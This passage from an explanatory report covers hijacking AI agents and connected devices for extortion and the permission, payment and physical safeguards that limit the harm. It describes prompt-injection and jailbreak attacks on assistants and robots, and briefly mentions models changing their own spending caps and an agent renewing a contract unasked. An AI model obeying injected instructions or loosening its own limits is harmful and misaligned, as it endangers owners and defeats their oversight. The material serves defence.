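The clearest example in a home comes from *Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 study by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair. They sent calendar invitations containing hidden instructions to a user of Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitations and followed the hidden instructions, turning off the lights in an apartment, opening the shutters and switching on the boiler. An attacker needs only the user's email address to send such an invitation.

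The researchers told Google in February 2025, six months before they published. Google added filters and asked users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, and said it knew of no criminal use. The study shows that an outsider can use a message to cause a physical effect through an assistant that the victim trusts. It is much weaker evidence that such an attack would work for extortion, since someone at home can close the shutters by hand, and someone away from home may not notice that the boiler is on until the bill arrives.

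RoboPAIR, a 2024 experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, used a separate language model to write requests that would make a robot ignore its safety rules. This is different from hijacking a robot, though the experiment is often cited as another example of it. The researchers tested the method on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled research robot and the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog. All three systems eventually agreed to harmful tasks that they had refused when asked directly, such as running into people or finding a good place for a bomb.

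In RoboPAIR, the attacker is the person talking to the robot. A user who persuades their own robot dog to do something dangerous has misused it but has nobody to extort. The attack would be more useful to an extortionist who had already broken into somebody else's robot and found that its model refused to cooperate. It could also be used on robots in shops or hotels, where any visitor may be able to speak to the model. The models that RoboPAIR tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current robots.

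A talk at a hacker conference in late 2025 combined both kinds of attack. According to the abstract published by CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao used prompt injection against the AI agent built into Unitree robots and gained full control of the robots' underlying computer. They also found a flaw in the cloud service that let them take over any internet-connected G1 robot. If the agent can run programs on the robot, an attacker who misleads it can go beyond the actions its developer intended.

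An outsider may be able to manipulate a robot through its camera, without speaking to it or sending it a message. CHAI, a study led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, placed printed signs in view of the cameras of AI-controlled vehicles and drones. The researchers chose both the wording and the appearance of the signs to influence the model. Their best success rates were about 95 per cent against a drone tracking an object, 82 per cent against a driving system and 68 per cent against a drone choosing where to land. They also misled a small robot car in a real corridor. Most of the tests used simulations or recorded images, and commercial self-driving cars have other sensors and planning software that could override a model's mistake.

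A live demonstration in Taiwan had a similar result but is harder to interpret. VicOne had trained a robot dog to take a boxing stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture when it saw one of a smiling woman. *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a June 2026 report from the Taiwanese technology site iThome, describes a researcher holding a flyer with large, aggressive wording in front of the woman's picture. The robot changed from the heart to the boxing stance. But the flyer also covered at least part of the picture, and the robot had only two gestures to choose from, so it may have switched partly because it could no longer see the woman properly.

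Signs that hijack a machine are poorly suited to extortion because they work only while they are in the machine's view, and the owner can take them down. An attacker could use one to cause a crash or steal a delivery, but not to keep control of the machine during a negotiation.

### Real ransom demands and laboratory ones

Researchers have been building ransomware for household devices since at least 2016, when the British security company Pen Test Partners showed a thermostat that turned up the heat and demanded one bitcoin. In 2020 Martin Hron of the security company Avast made a coffee machine spill hot water, run its grinder and display a ransom message until someone unplugged it. In 2018 IOActive built similar ransomware for NAO, a small humanoid robot, which stopped working and demanded bitcoin. The company argued that businesses might pay because a robot sent back to its maker for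 repair could be away for weeks.

The demonstrations showed that the devices could display a ransom note, but real cases are better evidence of whether owners would pay. On Christmas Day 2016, an American software developer posted a photograph of a relative's LG television showing a demand for $500. The malware was a type that usually infected phones. LG first offered a service visit for about $340, then explained how to reset the television for free, after which an owner would have had no reason to pay the ransom.

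In December 2019, someone took over a Texas couple's Ring security cameras and demanded 50 bitcoin, worth more than $300,000, through the speaker. The intruder could watch and frighten the couple but held nothing they needed returned.

The closest real counterpart to the laboratory ransomware involved the Cellmate, a chastity device that locks around the wearer's penis and that a partner can open from a phone. In October 2020, Pen Test Partners revealed that a flaw in the maker's online service let outsiders lock any of the devices. Criminals then locked some of them and demanded 0.02 bitcoin, a few hundred dollars, from each owner. The criminals controlled the lock remotely and could offer to release it, while the owners could not undo it through the app. But the maker had already shown that a screwdriver would open the device, and the owners who spoke publicly about the demands had not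 paid.

The DeadBolt gang made much more money. From January 2022, its ransomware encrypted thousands of QNAP storage devices, which families and small firms use for photographs and documents. The gang demanded 0.03 bitcoin from each owner, then about $1,100, and offered QNAP a master key for all the victims for 50 bitcoin, or nearly $2 million. QNAP does not appear to have bought the master key, but many owners paid. The Dutch police later tricked the gang into handing over 155 decryption keys.

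The owners who paid DeadBolt wanted their files, which a reset would not have brought back. But a television, lock or thermostat can usually be reset or replaced for less than a large ransom, so an attacker has to keep the demand small. DeadBolt's offer to QNAP is still the best evidence that extortionists have thought of charging the manufacturer to release all the victims at once.

### Holding a whole fleet

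The closest real case involving vehicles did not include a ransom demand. In 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop honking. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices that let it disable them when buyers fell behind on payments. A former employee used a colleague's account to operate the devices, apparently because he was angry about losing his job. He used the system's ordinary functions, so he did not need any knowledge of the cars' software. The devices existed because people who cannot drive to work have a strong reason to pay, and an extortionist could use the same pressure.

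Fortify Labs also regards ransomware as an overlooked risk for connected cars. How much a fleet's owner would pay depends mainly on how quickly it could restore the cars without the attacker. Suppose a car-sharing company has 2,000 cars that each earn $50 a day, and an attacker disables all of them. If technicians have to visit the cars and can reset 200 a day, the work takes ten days. The average car is out of use for 5.5 days, and the company loses $550,000 in income. If the attacker could release every car within a day, the company would lose only $100,000. In the terms used earlier, V is $450,000 plus the cost of the technicians. If the cars' maker could release them through its cloud service within a day, V would be zero.

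The company could test the attacker's promise by asking for the release of ten cars and checking whether they start. But the attacker could disable them again the next week unless someone had fixed the vulnerability that let the attacker in. A company that had fixed it might well be able to release the cars itself.

A threat to interfere with moving cars would be more frightening, and an attacker could make it before anyone was hurt. The company could respond by telling customers to stop driving. It would then face an outage whose cost it could estimate. That option is less useful for ambulances, or for robots that hospital staff depend on during a shift.

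An AI agent managing such a fleet would hold an account much like the one in Austin. If an outsider hijacked the agent and disabled the cars, the company could cut off the agent in minutes, but the cars would stay disabled until someone with separate access released them.

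## Permission designs that limit a hijacked agent

No developer can promise that an agent will resist every hijacking attempt, so owners have to plan for the attempts that succeed. The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its access and on the checks its actions must pass. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out the most serious thing an agent can complete without another independent decision. The agent in the small office building could send the firm's whole bank balance to a stranger and shut off the heating, because nobody approves individual payments or valve adjustments.

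### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs. The office building's agent both pays invoices and controls the heating, so a misleading invoice could leave the building cold. The firm could instead use one agent to read the inbox and pay invoices, and another to read the temperature sensors and control the valves. The heating agent would have no access to email, and the invoice agent would have no connection to the heating, so someone who hijacked the invoice agent could not use it to reach the valves.

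The firm can also keep most of its money in an account the agent can't use. If its main account holds $80,000, the firm could open a second account for the agent and put in $2,000 a week. A hijacker could then take only what was in the second account, as long as the agent could not order the weekly transfers itself. The firm can limit access to records in the same way. An agent that pays this month's bills does not need five years of bank statements, and a hijacker can't use the agent to copy records it cannot open.

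OpenAI advises companies not to give agents shared or long-lived passwords or keys. When someone assigns a task, the company's systems can issue a token for it, which the agent's software exchanges for a narrower credential that works for a short time on one system. In the 2025 Drift thefts, attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that expired after an hour would not have worked the next day unless the attackers could also renew them.

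A separate program, called a credential broker, can hold the bank key so that the key never appears in the model's text. When the model sends a request to pay an invoice, the broker checks the request, adds the key and sends the payment to the bank. A hijacker therefore cannot make the model reveal the key. The hijacker can still misuse the agent's connection to the bank, but only until the firm cuts it off, whereas a copied key would work from anywhere until the firm replaced it.

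Cutting off an agent requires both stopping its task and revoking its credentials. OpenAI's guide points out that stopping a task may not cancel a token the agent has already passed to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A firm that does only one may wrongly think it has regained control.

An extortionist who can change other people's access can lock them out, as happened in the German office building. An agent that pays bills or adjusts valves rarely needs to change passwords or remove users, so the owner can withhold that permission with little effect on the agent's work.

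Limiting an agent to its task is harder. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule that covers only payments would not catch this, since the supplier and the amount may both be allowed.

Strict rules can also make an agent much less useful. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, tested a least-privilege policy on a coding agent that writes its own commands. A program checked each command against an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted recipients, commands or destinations, and refused anything not on it. Usefulness fell by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which it was measured, so an agent that used to complete 100 tasks would complete 25 to 36.

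Permission rules can also be hard to write in advance. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) note that a fixed list for a travel assistant would have to include every place a customer might ask about. Their system learns the rules by recording what an agent does during a trial period, including the order in which it uses its tools. It then blocks or flags anything outside that pattern. The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial. It could also block rare but legitimate actions, such as paying an annual insurance premium that was not due during the trial.

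### Keeping outside text from choosing the actions

Least privilege limits which tools an agent has, while other designs limit how far an outsider's text can influence how the agent uses them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably meet this standard while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They propose six ways to restrict what an agent can do.

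| Design | How it works | What an outsider may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Word a request so that the model chooses the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside material | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
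| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Supply false information that the first model passes on unseen |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and the program then handles the outside text | Supply false information to the program |
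| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a search or action | Place misleading text in the search results |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent that reads a malicious file might send other documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, the attacker can at most get the file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a real invoice.

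The invoice agent cannot fully meet their standard, because its job is to make payments in response to documents outsiders wrote. These designs can stop an invoice from making the agent email the tenants' records to someone, but they provide no way to check whether the firm owes the money.

### CaMeL and an electricity bill

The best-known version of "code then execute" is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. An example in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) of a payment that a defence should allow is a convenient way to show how it works. A user asks an agent to read a file called bills.txt and pay the electricity bill in it. The bill is for €156.90 and gives the electricity company's account number. CaMeL would handle the task roughly like this:

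1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the file. It writes a short program to open the file, extract the account number and amount, and make one payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program and opens the file.
3. A second model reads the bill and returns the account number and the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot pay anyone.
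4. The interpreter tags both values to show that they came from the file. The tags stay with the values and with anything the program calculates from them.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the values and their tags against the owner's policy. The policy might allow the payment if the account number matches the one on record for the electricity company and the amount is below €200.

If the file also contained a request to email someone the user's bank statements, the request would never reach the planning model, and the program has no step for sending email. But if the file contained a false account number, the program would pass that number to the payment step, and only the policy check could stop the payment.

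A permission policy has to check the right values. In an email example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient's address is tagged as untrusted because it comes from an untrusted message. The email can still be sent because the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted. That may be fine for replying to a stranger, but a payment policy that ignored where the account number came from would give little protection.

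*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which a coordinating agent passes work to several specialised ones. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately. The remaining successes all occurred because untrusted data from one agent entered another's instructions. A modified version that kept data and instructions separate between agents stopped every attack in 949 tests per model.

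This protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the modified version lowered it by another 3.2 points. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write instructions for handling a tool's output before seeing any of it. The drop was smaller for more capable models, averaging 13.4 points with ordinary CaMeL for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

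Those two models also gained the least security from CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1 per cent against the older GPT-4.1. On these figures alone, a firm using GPT-5.5 would lose some usefulness and gain no security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model may do better than the fixed attacks in their benchmark. CaMeL does not rely on the model to recognise an attack, so it probably helps more against an attacker who has practised on the same model.

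The tests also ran CaMeL without any policies, so they measured whether outside text could change the plan, not whether the final check would catch a false account number.

*INFUSE*, however, reports that a CaMeL-style control barely changed the attack success rate against its coding agent. Of the defences added in that test, the only one that measurably improved security was built into the model. The defences were adapted for an agent that writes free-form commands, so the results do not cover every use of CaMeL. A payment is easier to check than a free-form command because the recipient and amount are separate values.

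Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise several practical objections:

- CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, but a user may have copied part of it from a malicious message.
- It does not inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary could repeat a fraudster's payment request to the manager, who might act on it.
- Running two models takes longer and costs more.
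- A company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each one.

According to Tallam and Miller, the original system completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, and many of its failures occurred because it treated all untrusted data as equally risky. They suggest stricter checks for actions that are harder to reverse. They estimate that reusing plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary software could halve running costs and delays, but they base this on internal tests that they describe only briefly.

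### Meta's Rule of Two

A firm that cannot rebuild its agent around CaMeL can use a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and says that an agent should have no more than two of them in one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- It processes untrustworthy material.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

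If a task needs all three, Meta says a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should check them in another reliable way.

The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, has access to the bank account and makes payments. The firm could remove the first by letting the agent read invoices only from known suppliers. That would block most strangers, but not someone who had taken over a supplier's mailbox. The agent needs access to the bank account to do its job, so the remaining option is to let it prepare payments and have someone else release them.

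If the heating agent only reads sensors and controls valves, it has two of the three properties. It would gain the third if the firm let tenants email it to complain about the cold. A web form that accepts only a room number and a temperature would be safer, because a tenant could ask for 22°C but could not send the agent a paragraph of text.

Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or have more access than it needs, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule is also hard to apply to agents that work in the background, because asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta intends the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

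The rule also depends on what the owner considers sensitive. Meta's example of an agent without sensitive access is a web research assistant that runs in an isolated browser and has little to leak. An agent that controls a building's heating may hold no private data but could still do harm. An owner who thought only about confidential information might wrongly conclude that such an agent could safely read email from strangers.

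The rule doesn't distinguish between a $20 payment and a $20,000 one, so an agent that handles money also needs limits on amounts.

### Caps, allowlists and waiting periods

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, and an allowlist limits whom it can pay. A waiting period delays the first payment to a new recipient so that someone has time to notice and cancel it. These limits are reliable only if the bank or a separate program enforces them. If they are only instructions to the model, a hijacker may be able to override them.

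APort Vault, the payment competition described earlier, tested this kind of external check under five policies. Before each transfer, a fixed program compared the request with the policy, without relying on the attacker's conversation with the agent. The loosest policy allowed payments of up to $50,000 to anyone. Three others allowed one or three named recipients and capped payments at $500, $1,000 or $2,500. The strictest allowed no payments at all.

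The check stopped forbidden transfers while letting most transfer requests through. Under the three policies with named recipients, 25,370 of the checked runs included a successful payment. Uchibeke reports that the program refused 187 of 25,640 transfer requests. In 148 of those cases the recipient was not on the list, and the rest had an invalid amount, exceeded a limit or lacked a required code. An earlier APort study found a median time of 53 milliseconds for such a check, so delay is a weak objection to using it.

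Unlike the model's own judgement, a check that ignores the conversation can't be swayed by false claims made in it. Of the 140 forbidden transfers, 112 came from attempts that falsely claimed the recipient had already been verified. Some models accepted the claim, but the program found that the recipient was not on the list.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers even without the check. Uchibeke argues that firms using those models still need it, because all 14 readily requested payments under attack. The five may have made no forbidden transfers partly because the attackers had named permitted recipients.

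Uchibeke's results do not show how many legitimate payments the check would block, because every request came from an attacker. Although the observed failure rate was zero, Uchibeke calculates that the true rate could be as high as 0.38 per cent per competition session, after accounting for the many attempts made by the same people. The policies were also set up correctly, which may not be the case in a real firm.

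An allowlist also does not check whether a payment is owed. Under one policy, attackers got the models to request a payment in 79.4 per cent of runs, almost always to the one permitted recipient. The agent's instructions allowed documented payments to that recipient, so these runs did not break the policy. But a hijacker could use the same permission to make an agent pay a genuine supplier twice. That would be a nuisance, but the firm would know the supplier and could ask for a refund.

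### A limit on losses, worked through

Suppose the firm sets a cap of $500 per calendar day on everything the agent pays. An outsider hijacks the agent on the first day, and the firm stops it at the end of the third. The most the outsider can take is

daily cap × number of calendar days = $500 × 3 = $1,500

The maximum loss is the same whether the account holds $20,000 or $2 million, but it grows the longer a hijack goes unnoticed. Over 30 days it could reach $15,000, so the firm might add a monthly cap of, say, $3,000.

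A cap also limits what an extortionist could demand. Suppose the outsider takes $500 on the first day and demands money the next morning to stop. Paying would not bring back the $500. If the firm needs until the end of the third day to cut off the agent, it can lose at most another $1,000, so V is at most $1,000. If it can cut off the agent within an hour, V is at most $500.

A waiting period can reduce the loss further. Suppose every payment to a new recipient waits 48 hours, and the outsider requests $500 on each of the three days. The first payment goes out on the third day. The firm stops the agent before the other two go out and can cancel them, so it loses $500. With a 72-hour wait, it would lose nothing, but a new plumber would also have to wait three days for the first payment. The wait should also apply when an existing supplier's account number changes, because a fraudster may pretend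 to be that supplier.

The $1,500 limit holds only if the agent cannot change the cap. Most models in the Cornell Tech and Yale tests changed theirs. A single cap also has to cover all the ways the agent can pay. If a bank account, a card and a cryptocurrency wallet each have their own $500 cap, the agent can spend $1,500 in one day. The program must count pending payments as well as completed ones.

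If a $500 spending cap applies to each calendar day, a hijack that starts at 11:55 p.m. and ends ten minutes later could cost $1,000 because it spans two days. A cap on any 24-hour period would limit the loss to $500.

A cap on payments does not cover every loss. An agent might sign a two-year contract or order goods on credit, and the firm would get the bill later. The cap also does not stop the agent from copying records or turning off a building's heating. And it fails if the agent has signed a payment permission that someone can use after the firm has stopped the agent.

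### What a payment mandate has to fix

A payment mandate can set a recipient, an amount and a deadline, but the signature that releases the money may allow more than the mandate does, especially when an agent pays with cryptocurrency. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, November 2026) examines this gap.

In one example, a buyer lets an agent spend up to $25 on a coffee subscription by Friday. The agent asks the buyer's wallet to sign a permission that shows the right shop, amount and date. But with one common type of permission, the date only limits when someone can register the permission. Once registered, it has no end date and does not fix where the money goes. Someone who broke into the shop's systems a month later could still take the $25.

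You et al. conclude that a signed payment stays within such a mandate only if it fixes who receives the money, limits the total, and ensures that any transfer takes place within the permitted time. The limit on the total matters even when nobody is dishonest. If a payment seems to fail and the agent signs a second one for the same purchase, each signature may be for the correct amount, but together they allow twice what the buyer approved.

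Researchers tested 2,130 signed permissions and transactions that they had generated. Of these, 1,680 allowed some transfer that the buyer had not approved. One ordinary check compared the displayed details and expiry date with the mandate, and another used an allowlist of addresses. Both accepted 265 of the faulty permissions and transactions. Simulating the intended payment missed 840 of them. The researchers' own program, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the 450 that were sound.

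These numbers don't measure how common faulty permissions are in practice, because the researchers deliberately generated many kinds of error. They also wrote Closure and most of the tests, so as a partial safeguard they ran an automated testing tool that composed its own sequences of actions. The tool found a forbidden transfer for 49 of 56 faulty permissions and for none of the permissions Closure had accepted.

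The company that issued a payment card can check the shop, amount and expiry date before any money moves, but on a public blockchain, the software that controls the currency enforces only what the wallet signed. The companion paper *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,653 completed payment authorisations in the digital dollar USDC. For 98.7 per cent of them, anyone who held the signature could have submitted the payment. In the usual form of these payments, a thief still can't redirect the money, because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount. But the signature doesn't show which order the payment is for, so a shop has to keep its own records to distinguish two orders of the same price.

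An owner who relies on mandates should therefore check the signature as well as the on-screen summary. The loss limit depends mainly on whether anyone can still use the signature after the firm has cut off the agent.

### Human approval

Many of these designs leave the hardest cases to a person, which works only if that person has time to read the request and enough information to judge it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, notes that agents can carry out hundreds of actions a minute, far more than anyone can review, and that people respond by approving requests automatically or giving up on oversight.

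Reducing the number of approval requests would help. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of control. An agent could read ordinary information after a basic check. It would ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files if outside data was involved. Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as bank transfers, would need full checks and a stronger form of approval.

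Suppose the invoice agent makes 60 payments a week. A manager who has to approve all of them can easily miss a false invoice. If the agent can pay known suppliers up to $500 without approval, perhaps four payments a week will need review, and the manager can compare each of those with the order. The $500 cap and the supplier allowlist limit the damage from the payments nobody reviews.

The approval request also has to be clear. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the system involved and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A manager who sees "Allow the agent to use the bank?" has almost nothing to judge by, but would have good reason to refuse a request that reads "Pay $4,800 to Northside Heating, at an account number first used today, with no matching order."

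The bank or a separate payment program should produce the approval request from the actual recipient and amount, because a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as routine. Errico also warns that attackers can forge approval requests or make them show something other than the action that will follow. Research from 2026 found that approval sent through a channel the agent can reach may not constrain the agent. For large payments, the manager should therefore approve on a separate device, such as a phone that the agent cannot read or control.

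The approval should cover only the payment on the screen. Hua and colleagues propose an insurance system whose records link each approval to one action and its details, so permission to email Alice does not cover a changed message or a different recipient. A payment system can apply the same rule by cancelling the approval if the amount or account number changes.

A separate device does not help if the manager also believes the false invoice. For a new supplier or a changed account number, someone should call the supplier on a number the firm already has, not the one on the invoice.

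The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. An unapproved payment can usually wait until morning, at worst with a late fee, but waiting to restore heat can cause damage. The agent should therefore need approval to turn the heating off in January, but not to turn it back on.

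## Containing and recovering physical systems

Spending caps and approval rules are software, so an attacker who controls the computer that enforces them can switch them off. But machines can have protections that no software can change, which limit the physical harm a hijacked agent can do. If the owner can also get the equipment running again without the attacker's help, they have little reason to pay a ransom.

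### Protections outside the control software

The simplest safety interlocks contain no software. In many electric water heaters, a metal disc bends and breaks the circuit to the heating element if the water gets much too hot. No command can prevent this, because the disc responds only to heat. Hard limits on pressure and speed can work the same way. A spring holds a boiler's relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, and a lift has a mechanical brake that grips the rails if the car moves too fast.

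An electronic limit protects a machine only if the attacker cannot reach the device that enforces it. According to Laflamme, an intruder with full control of a Unitree G1 could disable the robot's collision detection. In the Triton attack, the plant's safety controllers were separate from its ordinary controllers, but the attackers could reach them over a network.

Owners can also restrict which commands reach a machine. Network segmentation divides a network so that computers in one part can contact only approved machines in another. In the small office building, the heating controllers could have their own network, with a single gateway that accepts only a few kinds of command from the agent.

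A one-way data link is a stricter control that lets temperature readings leave the control network but lets nothing back in. In the strongest version, the equipment on the control side can only transmit light and the equipment on the office side can only receive it, so a command has no physical path to the machine. An agent on the office side can still recommend settings but can't change them.

The last protection is manual control. A switch on the machine itself can make it ignore the network so a person can run it by hand.

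### One freezer and an unsafe command

Suppose a wholesaler keeps frozen fish in a cold room at −20°C. An AI agent makes the room slightly colder when electricity is cheap and decides when to defrost the cooling equipment. An outsider hijacks the agent, which then requests a target temperature of 50°C and an endless defrost.

| Protection | Effect on the command | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that accepts targets from −25 to −18°C and short defrosts | Stops it | The intruder reaches the controller by another route |
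| The same limits in the controller's settings | Stops it | Someone with administrator access changes the limits |
| Separate thermostat in the heater's power supply | Stops the heating, but the room still warms slowly | The part wears out |
| Separate thermostat that starts the cooling above −14°C | Stops the room from warming further | The cooling equipment itself breaks down |
| Separate thermometer with an alarm at −16°C | Raises an alarm only | Nobody answers, or help comes too late |
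| Manual switch | Restores the cooling once someone arrives | Nobody on site knows how to use it |

If the room has no backup thermostat for the cooling, the fish depends on the alarm and the technician. The time available after the alarm is

(temperature at which the stock spoils − alarm temperature) ÷ warming per hour

Suppose the wholesaler would have to throw the fish away at −10°C. With the cooling off, the room warms by 2°C an hour, so the technician has 6 ÷ 2 = 3 hours after the alarm. If the defrost heater is also running, the room warms by 6°C an hour and the technician has only one hour. A technician who needs two hours would save the fish only if the heater is off. The heater's thermostat can therefore give the technician enough time to respond to the alarm, although it does not keep the room cold.

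One of the November 2026 attacks was much like this. *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) reports that attackers changed the setting in cold rooms of the French blood service from about −30°C to 110°C. A technician noticed the rising temperatures during the night. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reports that monitoring and alarm systems at the three sites gave staff time to regain control of some of the equipment. Staff shut down the rest and moved its contents to other cold rooms. The service lost no blood products, so the rooms almost certainly never reached 110°C.

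The alarms worked there because staff responded and had other cold rooms to use. At 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland, monitoring systems also raised the alarm, and staff took chilled and frozen food off sale as a precaution.

Limits on settings are hardest to choose for commands that are harmful but plausible. At a frozen-food store in the Netherlands, someone changed a system from −20°C to −10°C, and the supplier intervened quickly, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026), an article built around the views of a company that sells secure remote access. A maximum of −18°C would have blocked that command. But an owner who sometimes uses the room for chilled food might have set the maximum at 5°C, which would have allowed the change.

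### What the authorities recommend

On 5 November 2026, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the federal departments of health, agriculture and transportation warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration controllers around the world. The three departments were involved because the same kinds of controller protect medicines, food and refrigerated lorries. *FBI issues warning as hackers target grocery store refrigerators* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the FBI mentioned the attack on the blood service without naming the country. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) lists fires as well as spoiled stock among the possible effects.

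Most of the agencies' advice is about keeping intruders out. Owners should take controllers off the public internet, separate them from business networks, replace default passwords and allow changes only from approved devices. They should also install updates, retire controllers their makers no longer support, and keep tested backups offline.

The advice also includes limits on the equipment settings that controllers can command, with an alert if anything goes outside them. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) suggests that these limits may matter most in practice, because they reduce the damage no matter whose password the intruder has. They therefore also suit a hijacked agent, which already has a valid password. They work only if the intruder cannot change them too. IntelFusions adds that attackers may be able to stop operators from seeing the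 current temperatures, so it helps to have a thermometer that does not depend on the controller.

Owners can act on some of this advice quickly. Coker (2026) reported in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* that the number of internet-exposed controllers from the two product lines involved in the European attacks had fallen by 53 per cent, according to the security company Censys. Censys thought suppliers or owners had probably disconnected the controllers that were no longer exposed. Almost half were still exposed on the day of the US warning, more than three weeks after the French attack.

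The November warning does not cover AI agents. The main official guidance on them is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It lists prompt injection as a risk, but much of its advice would help just as much against an AI system that simply made mistakes.

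The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they are unreliable and can invent information. They observe that language models are more common in office systems, while simpler predictive models typically work closer to the machinery. For an AI system that does control equipment, they recommend:

- keeping a person involved in its decisions, because a problem can grow before operators notice it
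- a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails
- sending data out of the control network for the AI to use, without giving it lasting access back in
- testing on separate equipment before the AI touches the real process
- contracts with suppliers that let the owner turn AI features off

The agent in the office building would break several of these rules because it opens and closes valves without anyone approving each change, but compliance is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly cover office systems, so an owner who wants to follow the guidance has few detailed rules to go by.

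US agencies have since issued several narrower warnings. In June 2026, CISA gave owners of fuel-tank gauges much the same advice about passwords and internet access. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat* describes an August warning about attackers using AI-generated scripts to study Siemens controllers in American factories. Both warnings are about outsiders attacking equipment directly, so the December 2025 guidance remains the closest official advice for owners who have put an AI system in charge.

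### Signed firmware and known good versions

An attacker who replaces a machine's firmware can remove any limit that the firmware enforces. The usual defence is signed firmware, which uses the same mathematics as the ransomware key described earlier, except that the machine's manufacturer holds the private key.

The maker first calculates a digital fingerprint of the new firmware. In a toy example with the same keys as before, the fingerprint is 4, though real signatures use far larger numbers. The maker signs it with the private key, 7, by calculating 4⁷ = 16,384, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, 16. The device receives the firmware with this signature and uses the public key, 3, to calculate 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. That matches the fingerprint of the file, so the device installs it. If someone has altered the firmware and its fingerprint is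 now 5, the numbers do not match and the device refuses it. A working signature check would stop the altered update files that Unitree's robots accepted.

An intruder might still write altered firmware directly into a device's memory. Secure boot guards against this. When the device powers on, it first runs a small program that nobody can change. That program checks the next program's signature before starting it, and each program then does the same for the one after it.

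Many devices also keep the previous firmware when they install a new version, and go back to it if the new one fails to start. The owner knows the old version works, but it may contain the flaw that let the attacker in. Some devices therefore refuse to install older versions, which prevents the owner from going back if a new version causes trouble. An owner who has to restore an old version after an attack should keep the machine off the network until a corrected version is available.

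None of these measures checks whether a command is sensible. The refrigerators in France could have spoiled the food even with genuine firmware, because defrosting is one of their normal functions. Genuine firmware can also have flaws. RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn’t* reports that Copeland and Danfoss had to issue updates for some of their refrigeration controllers. Restoring the firmware may also leave the attacker's settings in place if the device stores them separately.

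A compromised maker's account is worse, because if attackers can use it to get the maker's systems to sign their file, every device will accept the file as genuine. Makers can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each update and by sending it to a few machines first. If a maker with 100,000 machines sends an update to 1 per cent of them on the first day and then notices a fault, only 1,000 machines need repair. Attackers may also be able to use the same account to send ordinary commands, as in the vacuum cases, which requires no new firmware.

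### Rules for vehicle makers

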